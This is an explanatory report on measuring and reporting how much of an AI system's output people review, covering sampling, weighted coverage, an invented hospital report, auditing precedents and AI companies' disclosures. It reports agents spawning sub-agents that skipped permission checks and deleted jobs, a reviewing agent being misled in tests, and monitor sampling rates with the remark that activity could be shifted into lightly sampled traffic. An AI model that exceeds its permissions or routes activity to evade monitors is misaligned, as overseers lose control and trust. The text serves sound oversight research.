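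How precisely random reviews measure an error rate depends much more on their number than on their share of all outputs. A sample of 300 is about as informative for 900,000 outputs as for 9,000, so a large organisation needs to review only a tiny share at random. Small teams have a harder choice. The company with 300 outputs a day and time to review 80 could make eight of those reviews random, but it would need 38 working days to reach 300, and by then it might be using a different model. It could instead do 20 random reviews a day for the first three weeks after each new version and fewer after that.

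Deterrence, by contrast, depends on the share of outputs reviewed. Reviewing 300 of 9,000 outputs gives each a 3.3% chance of review, so the expected penalty cancels the gain from cheating only if the penalty is at least 30 times that gain. Das and colleagues cite Chinese export-control fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover. With penalties of that size, an auditor would have to check 10% to 20% of cases.

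Random review needs to cover a larger share of high-stakes outputs than of the rest. If 90 of the 9,000 outputs passed over have high stakes, an even sample of 300 would include about three of them. The organisation could instead review 60 of the 90 at random and 240 of the other 8,910. To estimate total errors, it would count each error found in the first group as 1.5 errors and each one in the second as about 37. The estimate for ordinary outputs would be slightly less precise, but the organisation would have checked two-thirds of the high-stakes outputs, where a wrong score could do the most harm.

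## How review coverage should be reported

An organisation may have to tell managers, customers or regulators how thorough its reviews are. The simplest figure is *review coverage* by count, the share of outputs that people reviewed. In the hospital's six-output queue, staff review two outputs under all four selection rules, so coverage is always 33%, but the loss they avert ranges from $145 to $1,000 depending on the rule.

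Coverage can also give some outputs more weight than others. If output i has weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if people reviewed it and 0 if they didn't, then

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The table shows coverage weighted by stakes (L) in one column and by expected loss (p·L) in the next. The last column shows the share of expected loss that the reviews avert, which also depends on how often reviewers correct errors.

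| Selection rule | Coverage by count | Coverage by stakes | Coverage by expected loss | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-only | 33% | 3% | 31% | 1.8% |
| Stakes-only | 33% | 84% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Expected-loss | 33% | 14% | 81% | 6.5% |
| Value-based | 33% | 39% | 62% | 12.5% |

A hospital that used stakes-only selection could truthfully report coverage of 84%, 33% or 14%. Even 100% coverage would prevent only 20% of the expected loss, because reviewers can rarely correct the forecast or the research synthesis.

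### Measures that favour their own rule

Each rule has the highest coverage when outputs are weighted by the score that rule uses. Stakes-only selection ranks first when outputs are weighted by stakes, and expected-loss selection ranks first when they are weighted by expected loss. Uncertainty-only selection would rank first, at 65%, if they were weighted by uncertainty, p(1 − p). An organisation that measures coverage with the same score it used to select outputs will therefore always seem to have chosen a good rule.

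Value-based selection comes first in the last column for the same reason, but a real hospital would have to estimate that column. If it made the earlier mistake of believing that reviewers correct half the errors in the forecast, it would report averting 23% of the expected loss when the true figure was 9%. The mistake makes the reviews less useful and nearly doubles the figure the hospital reports.

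Park and colleagues faced this problem in their benchmark, where one measure weighted the remaining errors by the same repairability and impact ratings that their ranking used. When they changed the repairability ratings at random, ranking by review value always beat ranking by risk on this measure. On their main measure, which didn't use those ratings, the largest changes cut the success rate of ranking by review value to 84%. They therefore treat the weighted measure as background information.

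A coverage report needs some evidence that doesn't come from the selection score. The most useful evidence is the errors reviewers corrected, the errors they found in randomly selected outputs, and the number of planted errors they caught.

### Why coverage can fall while oversight improves

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted environment and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that now handles these requests. In the paper's illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have gone to a person. The second agent approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask a person after the other three. The share of actions sent to a person fell from 7.2% to 0.03%.

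Whether oversight improved depends on how many dangerous actions people and the second agent would each have stopped. The second agent rejected 90.3% of test actions in which a coding agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for people, but Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Codex users are similarly inattentive, oversight got much better even as human review almost disappeared. However, the second agent doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the total, and OpenAI found ways to mislead it in testing.

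A measure that counts only approvals also misses other kinds of oversight, such as interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code are about twice as likely as new users to let it run without any manual approval, but they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Coverage can also change because the number of outputs changes. The company that reviews 80 of its 300 daily outputs has 27% coverage. If its agents also start making 700 spelling corrections a day that nobody needs to check, coverage falls to 8%, even though people still review everything they reviewed before.

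The reverse happens when reviewers take on too much. In the earlier fatigue example, a person who reviewed 80 outputs a day instead of 50 corrected about a third fewer errors. Reported coverage can also overstate how much people review. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules in practice allowed almost any command. A company whose policy required approval for every command could claim full coverage while many of its developers rarely saw a prompt.

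### A report that readers could check

The table shows part of a report for an invented month. The hospital's AI tools produced 10,000 outputs. Staff classed 400 as high-stakes, with a typical loss of $20,000, and the rest as ordinary, with a typical loss of $500.

| | High-stakes | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Mandatory reviews | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reviews selected by the rule | 120 | 600 | 720 |
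| Random reviews of the other outputs | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Coverage by count | 75% | 9.4% | 12% |
| Errors corrected in mandatory reviews | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Errors corrected in reviews selected by the rule | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| Errors corrected in random reviews | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Estimated errors remaining | 4 | 381 | 385 |
| Plausible range | up to 10 | 187 to 695 | |

The hospital would add some details that don't fit in the table:

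- **Rule:** staff review an output if the estimated value of review, p·s·L, is above $30. Each review takes about 15 minutes.
- **Weights:** the typical losses above, which give 50% coverage by stakes.
- **Mandatory reviews:** every change to a patient's dose.
- **Detection test:** reviewers caught 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75% (95% interval 62% to 85%).
- **AI systems:** the version of each tool and the date of any change.

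A reader can recompute the estimate for ordinary outputs from these figures. Reviewers found nine errors in the 300 randomly sampled outputs. Since they catch 75% of errors, the sample probably contained 12, or 4%. That implies 360 errors among the 9,000 outputs that the rule did not select, of which 351 remain after the nine corrections. Reviewers also corrected 90 errors in the outputs that the rule selected, which suggests that those outputs contained 120 and that 30 remain, bringing the total remaining to 381.

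The range of 187 to 695 accounts only for chance in the random sample. The detection test adds uncertainty. The estimate rises to about 480 if reviewers actually catch 62% of errors and falls to about 325 if they catch 85%.

Reviewers checked a random half of the 200 high-stakes outputs that the rule did not select and found no errors. Each error in that group had a 50% chance of being in the sample and a 75% chance of being caught if it was, so reviewers had a 37.5% chance of finding it. If the group had contained six errors, they would have missed all of them about 6% of the time. With seven errors, they would have done so about 4% of the time. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the group contains no more than six. Reviewers also corrected 12 errors in the other 200 high-stakes outputs, which suggests they missed four there.

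Those four errors are in outputs that people have already reviewed, so every coverage measure counts them as safe. At $20,000 each, they account for about 30% of the estimated remaining loss but only 1% of the remaining errors. Reviewing some high-stakes outputs a second time might be more useful than increasing coverage.

The *correction yield* is the share of reviews that correct an error. It was 14% for reviews selected by the rule, 4% for mandatory reviews and 2% for random ones. But assuming each correction averted the typical loss for its class, mandatory reviews averted an average of $750 each, compared with about $313 for reviews selected by the rule and about $11 for random ones. The mandatory figure is based on only three errors, so it could easily be very different next month. Although random reviews averted the least, the hospital couldn't have made its estimates without them.

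The report should separate human reviews from automated ones. It should also separate reviews done before release from those done afterwards, because only a review before release can stop an error from taking effect. It should state how many correct outputs reviewers made incorrect. Lonkar recommends recording the time and reason for each reviewer's action, along with any later correction. An outside auditor could then check the totals against a random sample of reviews.

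### Comparing one month with another

Suppose the hospital decides that a high-stakes error typically costs $50,000 instead of $20,000. Its coverage by stakes rises from 50% to 62%, although staff haven't reviewed any more outputs. Coverage within each class stays the same, so it is the safer figure to compare.

Even this comparison fails if outputs change class. Nobody read 100 of the 400 high-stakes outputs. If the hospital reclassified those 100 as ordinary, its high-stakes coverage would rise from 75% to 100%. Lonkar argues that an organisation must fix its weights, classes and limits before seeing any test results. When it has good reason to change them, it can report at least one month under both the old and new versions, so that readers can tell how much of the change in coverage came from the new definitions.

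Correction yields are harder to compare after the hospital switches AI models. Suppose the yield for outputs selected by the rule falls from 14% to 7%. The new model may make half as many errors, or it may make the same number but of kinds that reviewers miss more often. Random reviews can't show which, because the same reviewers would miss the same kinds of errors. The hospital needs to repeat its detection test with planted errors that resemble the new model's mistakes.

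The mix of AI systems can also change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports how often a person reviewed an AI agent's pull request before it was merged into an established public project. Between 7 May and 5 June 2026, people reviewed 55.7% of a sample of 230. A later update from Amplifying reports that they reviewed 45.5% of 268 between 16 July and 14 August. The drop is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly explain.

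Developers may also have switched agents. In the first period, people reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests and 33.3% of Claude Code's. If about 19% of all pull requests had moved from Cursor to Claude Code, the overall rate would have fallen by ten percentage points even if people reviewed each agent's work as often as before. To rule this out, an organisation can compare each agent's review rate between the two periods, or recalculate the overall rate for both periods using the first period's mix of agents.

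### What auditors learned about coverage

Financial auditors have long had to choose between counting the sites they cover and weighting them by size. Suppose a company has 40 sites, and the five largest bring in 80% of its revenue. Auditors who visit those five cover 12.5% of sites and 80% of revenue. Either figure could be misleading if the main danger is fraud at a small site that nobody visits.

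In the United States, audits of companies' internal financial controls became a dispute about such percentages. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance* lists typical complaints about the auditing standard in force until 2007. Companies objected that auditors concentrated on reaching "arbitrary audit coverage percentages" and spent time on areas with little risk. The companies were paying for the audits, so they had an interest in less work, but regulators largely agreed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the standards, wrote a replacement. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) describes one of its improvements as basing tests of companies with several locations "on risk rather than coverage". (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board.)

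Two organisations that commented on the new standard doubted that auditors had enough reason to change their methods, and wanted the board to change its inspections to match the standard. People who review AI outputs could also have too little reason to change their methods if their employer adopts value-based selection but still judges them by how many outputs they check.

Some companies also wanted auditors to assess only how management had evaluated its controls. The SEC disagreed, because checking management's work would not necessarily show whether its conclusion was right. Auditors have to test the controls and give their own opinion. Similarly, an outsider who confirms that a hospital reviewed 12% of its AI outputs learns little about how many errors remain, and would need to check some outputs to find out.

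The later auditing rules in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010) make a related distinction between two components of audit risk: the risk that a company's accounts contain a serious misstatement, and the risk that the auditor fails to detect it. These correspond roughly to p and 1 − s. Coverage measures neither, so the hospital's report includes a detection test and an estimate of remaining errors.

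Tax authorities use several measures together. The US Internal Revenue Service publishes the share of returns it examines in different income groups, along with the extra tax its examiners recommend. It has also audited random samples of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula that selects other returns for audit. Few AI companies have published a comparable set of figures.

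### What AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often people are involved in the actions of AI agents built by its customers. It covered 998,481 tool calls, which are actions such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

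That is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the 73% figure would be almost the same whether people had checked all of them or none. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. It also could not see reviews in its customers' own systems. Agents that take many small steps count for more than those that take a few large ones. Being involved "in some way" is also a much looser standard than reviewing an output.

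Anthropic's figures for its own staff's use of AI are more detailed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary on a cybersecurity blog, lists how often automated monitors check internal activity. Every completion with extended reasoning from common agent systems is checked. A separate monitor samples 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. The monitors check activity only after it has happened.

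About half of the text from common agent systems passes through the second monitor at some point. But according to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anyone who saw only the average would have had little reason to expect such low coverage there.

Some activity was missing from the figures. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone.

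A much larger gap affected contractors who rated and tested Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges took place without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what it would have flagged. Anthropic could have reported throughout that people reviewed 100% of flagged conversations, because these exchanges would not have been counted. A model that Anthropic later used to check the conversations flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62. A coverage report should therefore list any AI activity that the organisation doesn't record, even if it can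 only guess the amount.

Surveys of companies that use AI provide weaker evidence. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let AI take such actions with no human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. The survey comes from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems. It counts organisations' policies, so it doesn't show how many actions people reviewed or how well they reviewed them.

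Most of these figures also leave out how quickly people act. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*. If people review outputs only after release, the organisation should also report the delay. A review the next day would count towards coverage but would have come too late for this leak.

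### Would a detailed report help people avoid review?

Someone who knows the hospital's $30 cutoff could work out how to stay below it. For an ordinary output with a typical loss of $500 and a 75% chance of correction, the cutoff corresponds to an error probability of 8%. A dishonest supplier could try to keep the estimated error probability for a padded invoice just below 8%.

The hospital can publish most of the report without revealing this. It could describe the rule in general terms, give coverage for each class, and state that every ordinary output has at least a one-in-30 chance of review. Knowing that minimum doesn't help the supplier predict which invoices staff will check. The IRS similarly publishes audit rates but keeps its scoring formula secret.

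An outside reviewer can read the full version of a redacted report. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic published a redacted version, showed the evaluation organisation METR the full text and asked it to comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on a report from February 2026, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on private evidence. This is better than asking the public to trust the company alone, but readers still can't check those conclusions.

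An AI system under review might also read the report. Anthropic left certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of AI training data, but it did publish the sampling rates. That seems a sensible distinction. A specific way to switch off the monitor would help anyone who learned of it, while a published rate of 0.2% mainly helps someone who can move their activity into the traffic sampled at that rate. Raising the rate would protect against that better than hiding it.

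A simple count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about stakes, and an auditor can check it against a log, so another objection is that an organisation could manipulate a complicated report more easily. But an organisation can also raise its count by choosing quick reviews or dividing easy work into smaller outputs. The company with 20 hours of reviewer time could give each of its 300 daily outputs four minutes and report 100% coverage. For a reviewer with the skill level used earlier (κ = 2), the chance of catching an error in any one output would fall from about 39% to 12%.

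An organisation can keep the advantage of counts by publishing the number of outputs and reviews in each class, so that readers who disagree with its weights can apply their own. In the invented month, someone who thinks a high-stakes error costs $50,000 can calculate the 62% themselves.

Detection tests are easier to manipulate than counts, because whoever writes the test decides how hard it is. OpenAI's reviewing agent stopped 99.3% of test attacks in three categories, but 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They think most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and they may be right, but readers could form very different impressions depending on which figure they saw. When Anthropic strengthened its automated check, the testing company Apollo Research measured the improvement on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.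 A hospital could similarly ask someone outside the review team to plant the errors, and publish a few examples after each test so that readers can judge their difficulty.
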